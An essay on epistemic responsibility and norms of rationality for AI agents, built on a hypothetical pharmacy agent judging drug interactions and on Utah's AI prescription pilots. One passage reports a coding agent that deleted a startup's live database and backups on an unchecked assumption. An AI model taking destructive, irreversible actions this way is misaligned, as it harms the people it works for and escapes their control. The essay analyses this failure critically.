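# Epistemic responsibility and norms of rationality as requirements for trustworthy AI agents

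## What is being asked of an AI agent that must reason responsibly?

An agent has epistemic responsibility if it can fairly be criticized or credited for what it believes and how it reasons, and asked to give its reasons. Norms of rationality are standards that beliefs or reasoning ought to meet, such as not believing contradictory things. Philosophers developed both ideas with human beings in mind, but they may also apply to computer systems that draw conclusions and act on them. Some people hold that reliably right answers are enough for such a system to deserve trust. Others hold that trust requires a reasoner, somebody or something that reaches conclusions for good reasons and can answer for them.

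### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A language model is an artificial neural network, a program that learns a task from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its basic task is to predict text, as Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Given the words "To be or not to", the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and will probably rank "be" highest. It writes by adding a token and repeating the step. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text. The resulting system continues any passage plausibly but follows instructions badly, so they train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked to produce a chatbot. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a chatbot therefore merely predicts words,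 because it confuses the task that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does.

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, in an extra stage of training, to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Reasoning models do better than ordinary ones on problems that take several steps, but this doesn't establish how far the written steps reflect what actually produced the answer. Engineers use the word "agent" for a language model connected to tools, databases and other software, so that its output can run a command or place an order.

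A chatbot's bad inference produces a bad sentence, which a reader may catch, but an agent's may lead to a bad action. In April 2026 a coding agent erased the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses, along with its recent backups, in nine seconds. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the agent found a mismatch in its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It assumed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, where developers try things out. If deletions in staging leave live data alone, and this deletion was in staging, then the live data was safe. That reasoning is valid, but the agent was not justified in relying on the premise that the deletion was in staging.

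That reconstruction depends on the word of the company's founder, Jer Crane, and on an explanation that the agent produced afterwards at his request, which is weak evidence of what went on inside it. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the agent's decision. The hosting company's interface allowed one call to wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation. In a post that The Indian Express reported in *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, he argued that instructions to a model are only advisory and that real safeguards belong in the infrastructure. On his account, nobody should have had to depend on the agent reasoning well, though better reasoning would have been welcome.

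Medicine is moving in the same direction, with more supervision. Since the winter of 2025–26, Utah has let a chatbot from the company Doctronic process renewals of prescriptions written by clinicians. In March 2026, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt because the medicines can have side effects or interact with other drugs, as Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* The state went ahead. About three months after the launch, it knew of no serious safety incident but had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every renewal. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes the original plan, in which doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions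 in each class of medicine and the system would then handle that class alone, sending any mistaken conclusion about a patient straight to the pharmacy.

### Arguments and inferences

Suppose a pharmacy uses an agent to clear prescriptions. The agent holds that nobody on drug A may take drug B, and that Ms Lee is on drug A. It should conclude that she may not take drug B.

The two claims the agent starts from are premises, and the claim it should reach is the conclusion. Together they form a valid argument, which means that the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. Validity concerns only this link between premises and conclusion. If Ms Lee stopped taking A last month and her record is out of date, the argument is still valid, but its conclusion may be false. PocketOS lost its data to this kind of error.

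Inference, in the sense that matters for a reasoner, is a step taken in time, from accepting the premises to accepting the conclusion on their basis. The pharmacy agent might store both facts about drug A but never bring them together, so that a valid argument is available but no inference takes place. It might also accept both premises and the conclusion, but accept the conclusion for some other reason. Accounts differ on what the step requires. Demanding accounts require the reasoner to appreciate that the premises support the conclusion, while more modest ones, which Millière and Buckner also survey, require only that the step be produced by a general procedure sensitive to the structure of the claims.

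### Rational, irrational and arational

To believe something is to take it to be true. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes belief from other ways of representing the world by its standard of correctness. Someone who believes they are head chef at a French restaurant is mistaken if the restaurant has another chef, even if the belief helps them cook, whereas someone who only imagines it is not mistaken. A standard of this kind is a norm because it specifies how something ought to be, which the thing can fail to meet.

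Norms of rationality come in two kinds. Substantive rationality means having the attitudes that the evidence or reasons support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of belief in astrology, which is substantively irrational because the evidence is against it, even if the believer's opinions all fit together. Structural rationality means having attitudes that fit together, whatever the evidence is. Suppose a man believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. These beliefs cannot all be true, so holding them together is structurally irrational, even though each might be reasonable by itself.

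In the pharmacy example, an agent that declares A and B safe together, contrary to every reference work in its database, is substantively at fault. An agent that accepts both premises about Ms Lee and also clears her for B is structurally at fault, and would be even if A and B were harmless. An inspector needs to know the pharmacology to find the substantive fault. She can find the structural fault using only the agent's answers and some logic, though these won't show which answer to reject.

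In a well-known case, Lois eats a piece of fish without knowing that it contains salmonella. The salmonella is an excellent reason not to eat the fish, yet Lois is not irrational, because nothing available to her pointed to it. For this reason, Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, think that the most promising reasons-based account of substantive rationality ties those reasons to the agent's evidence. Likewise, an agent that refuses B because of a stale record it had no cause to doubt has reasoned well but may still be wrong.

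Some critics of the two-way division, including John Broome, reserve the word "rational" for the structural kind. Others argue that if a person's evidence consists of her own mental states, then responding to it is just another way of making those states cohere, so the two kinds are really one. The usual reply is the case of a baseball fan who sincerely overrates the evidence that her team will win. Her belief is poorly supported, but her attitudes don't conflict with one another. This reply seems sound for assessing machines, since a system can easily be wrong about the world while being internally consistent.

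A set of claims is consistent when all of them could be true together. Coherence is a broader requirement that also covers credences, which are degrees of confidence from 0 to 1. For example, someone who is 0.9 confident that it will rain and 0.9 confident that it won't is incoherent.

These criticisms make sense only if the norms apply to the agent. Hofweber and colleagues contrast a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational because she breaks norms she is subject to, with a toaster, which is arational because it is subject to no such norms. So far, saying that the agent "holds" a claim has meant only that it stores the claim and can use it as a premise, which leaves open whether the agent is subject to these norms.

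"Rational" also has a thinner sense, in which a system is rational if it works as it is supposed to. Hofweber and colleagues call this the deflationary notion and contrast it with a representational notion, on which we assess the internal states behind the behaviour, as we do with people. Anybody who thinks that only output matters can use the deflationary notion alone.

### Three ways to get Ms Lee wrong

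The pharmacy agent is close to real products. In October 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which a system from August AI will screen refill requests for possible drug interactions, among other things. At first, prescribers will review each refill before it reaches the patient, but in later phases they will review it only afterwards, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

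The agent might clear Ms Lee for B even though its premises rule that out, which is a failure of inference. This is the most dangerous of the possible failures and also the easiest to detect, because anyone with the two premises can see that the answer is wrong. The agent may give the same wrong answer however the pharmacist phrases the question.

The agent might instead refuse B, correctly, but only because Ms Lee's file came first, if it refuses the first patient in every morning's queue. Both premises were in its records, but neither affected the result. Someone who saw only the refusal would find nothing wrong with it. If her file comes fourth tomorrow, the agent will clear her for B, and whoever is first will be refused a medicine that may be safe for them. Language models are prone to something like this. They can be "right for the wrong reasons", in Millière and Buckner's phrase, when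 they rely on a superficial pattern that happens to go along with correct answers.

Such failures matter for how regulators check medical agents. In another of the Utah pilots, an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Holland & Knight report that before human oversight is reduced, the company must reach 95 percent agreement with reviewing physicians and miss no case that calls for an immediate stop. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) gives early figures for Doctronic, whose system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, but the number of cases was limited and the doctors were taking part in the programme. Agreement rates don't directly show how a system reached its verdicts, so an agent that went by file order would score well as long as the dangerous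 cases happened to come first.

Defenders of output testing can rightly reply that shuffling the files exposes the errors, because a lucky pattern breaks down over a large and varied sample. This narrows the problem considerably but does not remove it, because a tester can only vary what she has thought of, and next year's patients may differ from the sample in some other way.

Another failure appears only when the same question is asked in two ways. The agent answers no to "May Ms Lee take B?" but yes to "Is Ms Lee allowed to take B?" The questions are equivalent, so at least one answer is false, and what happens to Ms Lee depends on how her pharmacist words the question. A reviewer who saw only the first exchange would have approved it. Here too the example reflects a known weakness, since superficial changes in how a task is phrased can make a language model's performance collapse. It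 is less clear what this weakness means. The model may have conflicting beliefs, which would make the agent irrational. But Millière and Buckner report another view from the literature on belief in language models, that such unstable answers cast doubt on whether the model has any settled beliefs at all. In that case, the agent may be closer to the toaster than to an irrational reasoner.

### Who can be asked to account for the answer?

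Suppose the agent clears Ms Lee for drug B, she falls ill, and her daughter asks why. An engineer might explain the event by pointing to a software fault, but the daughter may also be asking what reason there was to think the drug safe. A human pharmacist would owe her a reply to that question. Philosophers call this form of responsibility answerability, which means being open to a fitting request for one's reasons. The agent will produce some text if the daughter types the question in, but it is much harder to say whether it is then answering for its decision.

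A company can be legally liable for a prescription, and a clinician's name can appear on it, even if neither the company nor the clinician considered whether the patient should have the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and an injured patient keeps every legal remedy against it. But the state's licensing division agrees not to pursue a clinician who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) relays the explanation by Nolla's chief executive that its prescriptions will also bear a clinician's name, although no person writes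 them.

Good behaviour would not be enough to show that an AI agent can itself answer for what it does. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that conforming to a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. People who are blamed for breaking a norm have not conformed to it, but they can still be responsible because they can come to see the error and respond to it. Conforming is not sufficient because the conduct must also stand in the right relation to the agent, which it does not when it results from the file order. Fleig-Goldstein adds that responsibility is worth having. A driver who pleads incompetence may escape the fine but lose the licence, and a reasoner who disowns its mistakes loses its standing as competent and trustworthy.

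Ms Lee's case yields three demands on an artificial reasoner. Good inference requires the agent to reach the conclusion its premises support, and to reach it because they support it rather than by luck. Consistency requires that its answers could all be true together. Responsibility requires that someone, either the agent or a person accountable for it, can properly be asked for the reasons and has to give them. Meeting one demand does not guarantee meeting another. For example, an agent that refused every drug to every patient would be consistent but useless.

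A sceptic could say that a patient needs none of this from the agent. If the agent is nearly always right, and the company pays for its errors and fixes the fault, Ms Lee can rely on it as she relies on the pharmacy's scales. The two camps disagree about whether that would amount to trusting it, and whether she loses anything if it does not.

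## What makes a conclusion a good one to draw?

Good inference requires an agent to reach the conclusion its premises support, but a valid argument does not by itself settle whether the agent should believe that conclusion. Suppose a pharmacy's records list Ms Lee as taking drug A. She brings in a prescription for drug B and a letter in which her hospital doctors explain that they stopped A last week so that she could start B. The agent's premises, that nobody on A may take B and that Ms Lee is on A, still entail that she may not take B. Given the letter, the agent should stop believing that she is on A instead of drawing that conclusion.

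Gilbert Harman built a theory of reasoning on cases like this in *Change in View* (1986). Logic concerns what follows from what, whereas the principles of reasoning, for Harman, are principles for revising beliefs and intentions. Logicians call modus ponens (from p, and if p then q, infer q) a "rule of inference", but as Harman had pointed out in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984), it is not really about belief. Modus ponens holds without exception, but the matching advice to believe q whenever one believes the premises fails if q is absurd or conflicts with one's other beliefs. One may have to give up a premise instead, and the argument's validity doesn't determine which. In this case the doctors' letter does, but if Ms Lee had brought only her own recollection that she had stopped A, the agent would have had to weigh it against a database.

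A conclusion can be correct and still not be worth drawing. If Ms Lee is on drug A, it follows that she is on drug A or the shop sells umbrellas, and any other claim could replace the one about umbrellas. Harman's rule was that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities", because memory and time are limited. He applied it only to explicit beliefs, the ones a reasoner stores. Everybody believes implicitly that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, because it obviously follows from beliefs they do store, and such implicit beliefs take up no memory.

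*In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) corrects this rule. Suppose you have good evidence that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbour will take an umbrella to work. You have no interest in whether she takes one, but if the question crosses your mind, you surely do nothing wrong by answering yes. The paper suggests that any norm against clutter would govern which questions to ask and consider, not which answers to believe. This seems right for the pharmacy agent too. It should not produce disjunctions about pigs, but if a pharmacist asks an idle question and the records settle it, the agent should answer correctly. Avoiding clutter is also no excuse for missing a drug interaction, since the pharmacy uses the agent to check whether patients can safely take what their doctors prescribe.

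Harman's distinction also affects how to test for reasoning. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, argues that attending to it helps set the right standards for observing deduction in experiments. A tester who marked an agent down for every valid conclusion it failed to draw would penalize it for believing Ms Lee's doctors.

### From validity to belief

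We criticize people who accept two premises and deny what plainly follows, so logic must have some bearing on what to believe. Harman felt, "perhaps irrationally", that logic had something special to do with reasoning, though he thought no one had managed to say what. Philosophers who try to explain the connection look for a bridge principle, a general statement that if certain premises entail a conclusion, then a reasoner ought, or ought not, to have certain attitudes to those premises and that conclusion.

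The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* sets out John MacFarlane's classification of these principles. They differ in strength, depending on whether they concern what one ought to believe, may believe, or has reason to believe. They also differ in whether they concern believing the conclusion or merely not disbelieving it, and in scope, which is how much of the sentence the "ought" governs. The combinations yield eighteen principles, three of which illustrate most of the issues.

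The simplest principle is that if you believe the premises of a valid argument, you ought to believe its conclusion. Ms Lee's letter is a counterexample. John Broome also objected that every claim entails itself, so the principle obliges you to believe whatever you already believe, however carelessly you came to believe it. The principle is also too demanding. The axioms of arithmetic entail some theorems whose shortest proofs have more steps than there are protons in the visible universe, and nobody who accepts the axioms is at fault for failing to believe those theorems.

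One repair is to require belief only in the obvious consequences of what one believes. Harman objected that this restriction has no effect, because a chain of obvious steps can lead to any consequence. Feldman (1989), in a review of Harman's book, showed that this objection fails. Suppose P obviously implies Q, and Q obviously implies R, but P doesn't obviously imply R. Under the repaired principle, someone who believes P ought to believe Q, but she isn't required to believe R until she believes Q. Feldman is right about the logic, but a reasoner who obeyed the principle at every step would still come to believe R, and then whatever R obviously implies. The repair doesn't help with the letter anyway, because the consequence there is very obvious.

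A weaker principle is that if you believe the premises, you have a reason to believe the conclusion, though other reasons may outweigh it. This principle handles the letter well, because the records give the agent some reason to think that Ms Lee may not take B, but her doctors give it a better reason to think that she may. In a chapter of *Change in View* (reprinted in a 2008 anthology), Harman accepts the still weaker principle that if your beliefs immediately imply something, that "can be a reason" to believe it.

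Broome's point still applies, however. If the agent believes that Ms Lee is on drug A because of a clerk's typing error, that belief would count as a reason for itself. Harman might not object, since he held that one should not change one's view without a positive reason. But the principle is also too lenient, which is a worse problem. Suppose there is no letter, and the agent keeps both premises but denies that Ms Lee is barred from taking B. Under this principle, the agent has at worst given too little weight to one consideration, whereas most people would say that it has simply made a mistake.

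The remaining version forbids believing the premises while disbelieving the conclusion, where disbelieving a claim means taking it to be false, not just having no opinion. The "ought not" applies to the whole combination, so the agent can comply by accepting the conclusion or by giving up a premise. The principle therefore permits the right response to the letter and doesn't require anyone to believe trivialities.

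The prohibition on believing the premises while disbelieving the conclusion faces two problems. First, an agent that believes both premises but forms no view about whether Ms Lee may take B breaks no rule, yet it has failed at its job. Second, an author may believe every sentence in her carefully researched book but disbelieve that they are all true. MacFarlane regards this difficulty, which concerns large sets of beliefs, as an unresolvable conflict between obligations. For a single inference from a few premises, the prohibition still looks like the best of these principles. It has to be supplemented by a duty to reach a view on the questions that matter, which comes from the agent's work in the pharmacy and could not come from logic.

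None of this shows that logic is special. It is just as wrong to believe that a pill is red while denying that it is coloured, even though no law of logic connects the two. Harman makes a similar point about physics and chemistry. This doesn't undermine the assessment of an agent, since a pharmacist needs answers that respect the facts about drugs as much as the laws of logic.

### Inference under uncertainty

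Little of what a pharmacy agent relies on is certain. The philosopher Hartry Field proposed a bridge principle for credences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also explains. If n premises entail a conclusion C, then

credence in C ≥ (sum of the credences in the premises) − (n − 1).

An agent's doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument, where doubt is 1 minus credence, should be no greater than its doubts about the premises added together. Suppose the agent is 0.98 confident that nobody on A may take B and 0.95 confident that Ms Lee is on A. Its doubts are 0.02 and 0.05, so it should be at least 0.93 confident that she may not take B. With a hundred premises, each held at 0.99, the doubts add up to 1, so the minimum confidence for the conclusion falls to 0 and the argument may give the agent no ground for confidence, even though it is valid.

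Much evidence doesn't entail anything of interest. A positive test result makes a disease more likely without guaranteeing it, and Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence. The prior probability, P(H), is how probable the hypothesis was before the evidence came in. P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(E) is how probable it was whether or not the hypothesis is true. The result, P(H | E), is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

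Suppose drug B is dangerous for people with a certain kidney condition, and one in a hundred of the pharmacy's patients has it. A screening test comes out positive for 90 percent of people with the condition and, wrongly, for 5 percent of people without it. Ms Lee tests positive. The overall probability of a positive result is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or 0.0585. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she has the condition is 0.009 ÷ 0.0585, or about 0.15. It is this low because most patients don't have the condition. Of 10,000 patients, 90 of the 100 with the condition and 495 of the 9,900 without it test positive, so only 90 of the 585 positive results are correct.

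An agent that announced a 90 percent chance of kidney disease would have confused the probability of the result given the disease with the probability of the disease given the result. It might still be right to withhold the drug, because a 15 percent chance of serious harm is a good reason for caution. A sensible agent would ask for another test. If the errors of the two tests are independent, a second positive result raises the probability to about 77 percent.

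The figure of 0.15 is right only for somebody who knows nothing else relevant to Ms Lee's kidneys. Suppose her file also records a family history that places her in a group where one person in five has the condition, and the test works equally well in that group. The same positive result now gives a probability of 0.18 ÷ 0.22, or about 0.82. If the agent never read that page, it can calculate flawlessly and still be badly wrong about what its evidence supports. It violates what philosophers call the requirement of total evidence, under which a reasoner's confidence should reflect all the relevant evidence it has.

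Feldman reports that Harman classed "consider all relevant evidence" as a maxim of reflection, which concerns what to do before revising one's view, rather than a principle of revision. By this distinction, the agent with the unread page went wrong in reflection, before it began to calculate, so an auditor who rechecked only the arithmetic would find no error.

Harman doubted that finite creatures could reason with probabilities except in very special cases, because the number of probabilities to track can double with each added yes-or-no fact. Thirty such facts about a patient can combine in more than a billion ways. He concluded that belief is mostly all-or-nothing, and that people reason by looking for the view that best explains things while changing their existing beliefs as little as they can. A computer can handle far more combinations than a person, but it still has limits. Programmers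 avoid much of this growth by assuming that each fact depends directly on only a few others, so the accuracy of the answers depends on how well that assumption holds.

All-or-nothing belief has its own difficulty with probability, which Harman illustrates with Mary, who buys a ticket in a large lottery. She will almost certainly lose, and this is more probable than many things she can learn from a newspaper. Yet it seems wrong to say that she knows she will lose, and Harman found that intuitions waver over whether she may even believe it. An agent that can report a probability, such as 0.15 or 0.98, has less need to decide how probable a claim must be before asserting it outright, but it must still eventually approve the prescription or refuse it.

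### Right answers held for bad reasons

Philosophers say that a belief is based on the reasons for which the reasoner actually holds it. According to Leite, in *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*, basing a belief on a reason means holding it so that its justification depends directly on whether that reason is good. The agent that refuses the first patient in every morning's queue bases its refusal of Ms Lee on the order of the files, so it gets no credit for the good justification in its records.

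Leite offers a parallel from action. Two friends are having dinner in a noisy restaurant. One leaves for the restroom and tells the other to finish her chocolate terrine. He doesn't hear her, but eats it anyway. He was entitled to the dessert, but he is still open to criticism because he didn't know he was.

If a reasoner's habits reliably produce true beliefs, why does it matter if she draws a conclusion on a bad basis? Leite accepts that she is better off than somebody who makes a lucky guess. But he argues that responsibility depends partly on the reasoner's own point of view, and if she doesn't regard her premise as supporting her conclusion, then from that point of view she is only guessing. This argument is persuasive for people, but it is less clear that it applies to a pharmacy agent, since nobody has yet shown that the agent has a point of view.

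Basing also matters in practice, even to someone interested only in output, because the basis of a belief determines what happens to it when circumstances change. If the agent refuses B because Ms Lee is on A, it will withdraw the refusal when she comes off A, and it will also refuse B to the next patient on A. If it refuses her because of the file order, it will do these things only by chance. The pharmacist can infer almost nothing about the next case from one correct refusal unless she also knows what it was based on.

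Even a good basis can fail to give a reasoner knowledge. Suppose Ms Lee has stopped taking drug A, though the agent has no reason to suspect it, and now takes drug C, which also rules out B but isn't in her record. The agent refuses B because it believes she is on A. The refusal is correct and the agent reasoned well, but it doesn't know that she may not take B. According to a principle in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, reasoning that essentially depends on a false conclusion, even at an intermediate step, cannot yield knowledge. The agent would deserve blame if it had relied on the file order, but it doesn't here. Still, if the pharmacist corrects the entry about A the next morning and hasn't yet heard about C, the agent will clear Ms Lee for B, which may harm her.

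### Shortcuts and negligence

No agent can check everything, and an agent reviewing prescriptions that tried to would never approve one. Harman observes that practical considerations bear on whether to look into a question, how long to spend on it and when to stop. Leite describes a belief as responsible when the reasoner has done as much as can reasonably be expected to get at the truth. This includes gathering evidence with suitable diligence and not culpably neglecting relevant information.

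How much checking an agent should do depends on how much effort the check takes, how likely it is to change the answer, and how bad a mistake would be. Suppose one medical record in fifty is out of date. If Ms Lee wants a skin cream that doesn't interact with any medicine, the agent reasons well by relying on her record, because checking it could not affect the decision. If she wants a drug that could kill her if combined with another, and her record doesn't list that other medicine, the agent should ask her what she is taking. Asking takes so little effort that failing to do so would be negligent even when the record is accurate.

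If the founder's account is right, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database failed this standard. It relied on an unchecked assumption, which might have been harmless when reading a file but was negligent when wiping a storage volume.

Reasoners also take a shortcut when they keep an old belief without remembering why they formed it. Harman defended this, arguing that people cannot keep track of their original reasons and would clutter their minds if they tried, so they should give up a belief only when they positively think their reasons for it were bad. Feldman replied that people often have a fresh justification for an old belief. He had forgotten how he learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right. He thought that an old belief without such support is unjustified, like a conviction that Sunday's picnic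 will be sunny when one has seen no forecast. An undated entry that puts Ms Lee on drug A is like the belief about Cuomo if the pharmacy's records are generally accurate, and like the belief about the picnic if they are not.

Harman's defence is what Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, calls a hardness argument. It claims that because one of two methods is too hard, the other must be the rational one. Millgram thinks Harman's use of such arguments illustrates their pitfalls. They have at least one weakness when applied to machines, because what is hard depends on who is reasoning. A human pharmacist can't remember the source of every belief, but a database can easily store a source and a date with each entry, so the limits of human memory don't excuse an agent that discards this information. Other tasks are harder for the agent. A pharmacist may notice that the woman at the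 counter looks ill, but an agent that receives only text can't see her.

An easier method is not good enough just because another is difficult. If the agent cannot find out in time whether Ms Lee still takes A, it can withhold its verdict and pass the prescription to a pharmacist.

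## What does rationality require of a whole set of answers?

A pharmacy agent may give hundreds of answers a day. A pharmacist who checks them one at a time could approve every one even though they cannot all be true. Philosophers have stated several requirements on whole sets of beliefs that rule out such inconsistency. Whether these requirements apply to language models is a separate dispute, so we assume for now that the agent's settled answers express beliefs.

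### Four requirements

Write B(p) for "the agent believes p" and c(p) for its credence in p.

- No contradictions: the agent never has both B(p) and B(not-p).
- Joint consistency: if the agent believes p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then all these claims could be true together.
- Closure under obvious consequence: if the agent's beliefs obviously entail q, and it is considering whether q, then B(q).
- Probabilistic coherence: c(p) is never below 0; c(p) is 1 if p is a logical truth; and c(p or q) = c(p) + c(q) if p and q cannot both be true.

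Under the laws of probability, c(p) and c(not-p) add up to 1, because exactly one of p and not-p is true. Daoust (2020) calls this Credal Consistency and pairs it with the ban on contradictions, which he calls Belief Consistency.

The ban on contradictions still allows some sets of beliefs that cannot all be true. Suppose the agent believes that nobody on drug A may take drug B, that Ms Lee is on A, and that she may take B. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, so no belief contradicts another, but all three cannot be true. Closure exposes the inconsistency. The first two beliefs obviously entail that Ms Lee may not take B, and an agent that drew this conclusion would contradict its third belief.

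Joint consistency and closure both need limits. An inconsistency can be so subtle that only a long proof would reveal it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers therefore count inconsistent beliefs as irrational only if the reasoner recognizes the inconsistency. That standard is reasonable for people but too lenient for an agent that never compares its answers and so never recognizes a conflict. John Broome limits closure to conclusions the reasoner cares about, and others limit it to conclusions she attends to. On either version, once a pharmacist asks whether Ms Lee may take B, an agent that keeps both premises has to answer no.

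### Different answers that do not conflict

An agent can give different answers at different times without being inconsistent. In the kidney example, the probability that Ms Lee had the condition rose with each positive test, and each figure was right for the evidence available at the time. Philosophers call this way of updating conditionalization. When the agent learns E, it sets its new credence in H to its previous credence in H given E.

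Two answers do not conflict if they answer different questions. "May Ms Lee take B?" and "May Ms Lee take B at half the usual dose?" can have different correct answers. The same words can also have different correct answers on Monday and Friday if she stopped taking A in between. A tester counting conflicts must first check that both questions mean the same thing and concern the same situation, which in a pharmacy may take medical knowledge.

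An agent may also change its mind without new evidence, because it notices a mistake. If it reports that it misread a dose this morning and withdraws its approval, it doesn't stand by both answers at once. If it instead gives the opposite answer in the afternoon without withdrawing the morning's approval, the pharmacy has two conflicting answers in force, and staff may act on either.

An agent that openly changed its mind every hour without new evidence would never contradict itself at any single moment, but nobody could use it. Many philosophers think rationality also forbids abandoning beliefs arbitrarily. Others deny that rationality constrains how a reasoner's beliefs at different times fit together, though they could still fault this agent for ignoring its evidence. A short period of inconsistency after new information arrives is more excusable, because any limited reasoner needs time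 to adjust its other beliefs.

### Bets and accuracy

Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it won't. These credences add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so they break the laws of probability. Two well-known arguments try to explain what is wrong with that.

In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used betting to argue that an agent's credences should obey the laws of probability. On this approach, an agent with a credence of 0.7 in rain will pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If the agent also has a credence of 0.5 in dry weather, it will pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent gets $1 back and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If the credences had added up to less than 1, the bookmaker could have profited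 by buying the tickets from the agent instead. A set of bets with a guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book. The English philosopher Frank Ramsey had made the point earlier, but only in passing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, this has led to considerable confusion about what he meant to show.

Critics reply that being open to a loss is not the same as being irrational. The agent might never bet, and the loss requires somebody who knows its credences and wants to exploit them. David Christensen, among others, concludes that the loss reveals an existing irrationality but doesn't explain it. On this view, the agent is irrational because it values a pair of tickets at $1.20 when the pair is certain to pay exactly $1. This is a better argument, but it assumes that the agent should value the pair at the sum of what it would pay for each ticket.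 Anybody who doubts that credences should add up in the required way may also doubt that prices should.

In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce offered an argument based on how far credences are from the truth, rather than on money. The ideal credence is 1 in a true claim and 0 in a false one. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, squares the gap between each credence and its ideal value and adds the results.

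| Credences in rain and no rain | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The pair of credences that adds up to 1 is more accurate whatever happens, and the agent can work this out without checking the weather. Joyce proved that for every set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys them and is certain to be closer to the truth.

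The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* gives a similar argument against contradictory beliefs. Suppose a true belief scores 1, a false belief −2 and a suspended judgement 0. Someone who believes both that it will rain and that it won't is certain to score −1, so she would do better to suspend judgement on both.

Joyce's argument depends heavily on how we measure inaccuracy. If we add up the gaps without squaring them, both pairs score 0.8 if it rains and 1.2 if it stays dry, and the advantage disappears. Defenders answer that unsquared gaps reward exaggeration. An agent with credence 0.6 in rain would expect its own credences to have an inaccuracy of 0.96, but would expect only 0.8 if it pretended to be certain of rain. Measures without this defect are called strictly proper, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to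 Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* reports that they are now the most common choice. A critic can respond that this test already uses probabilities to calculate the agent's expected inaccuracy, and so comes close to assuming what Joyce set out to prove.

Even with the right measure, the argument establishes only that the agent could improve on its present pair of credences. The agent needs evidence to decide which pair to adopt instead. If the sky is black with cloud, the evidence may support 0.9 for rain and 0.1 against. That pair is coherent, but its inaccuracy would be 1.62 if the day stayed dry, much worse than the original pair's 0.74. Meacham challenges claims to have derived the norms of evidence from accuracy alone.

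### The author who expects mistakes

Probabilistic coherence also helps with a problem that joint consistency cannot handle. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) introduced the case of an author who believes every claim in her book. Readers have found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also believes, and says in the preface, that this one must contain some too. Each of these beliefs seems sensible, but she knows that they cannot all be true.

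Suppose the book makes 1,000 independent claims and she is 0.99 confident of each. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. She should expect about ten errors, and believing there are none would be reckless. If every claim instead came from the same source, they might all be true or false together, and the probability of a faultless book could be as high as 0.99. Most books and databases are between these two cases.

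An agent relying on a pharmacy database with 1,000 such entries would be in the author's position. To be totally consistent, it would have to deny that any entry is wrong, which is absurd, or give up some entries without knowing which ones are wrong. It would have to cut the database to 68 entries before the set was more likely than not to be free of errors, and it would then know almost nothing about its patients.

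Makinson tentatively concluded that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set is not. He noted the "perhaps unwelcome" consequence that she must change her beliefs if she wants a rational set. In *Putting Logic in its Place* (2004), Christensen instead gives up the requirement that all-or-nothing beliefs be consistent and closed under logical consequence, but keeps the requirement that credences obey the laws of probability. A credence of 0.99 in each of the 1,000 claims is compatible with a credence of 0.99996 that at least one is false, so the author has nothing to correct.

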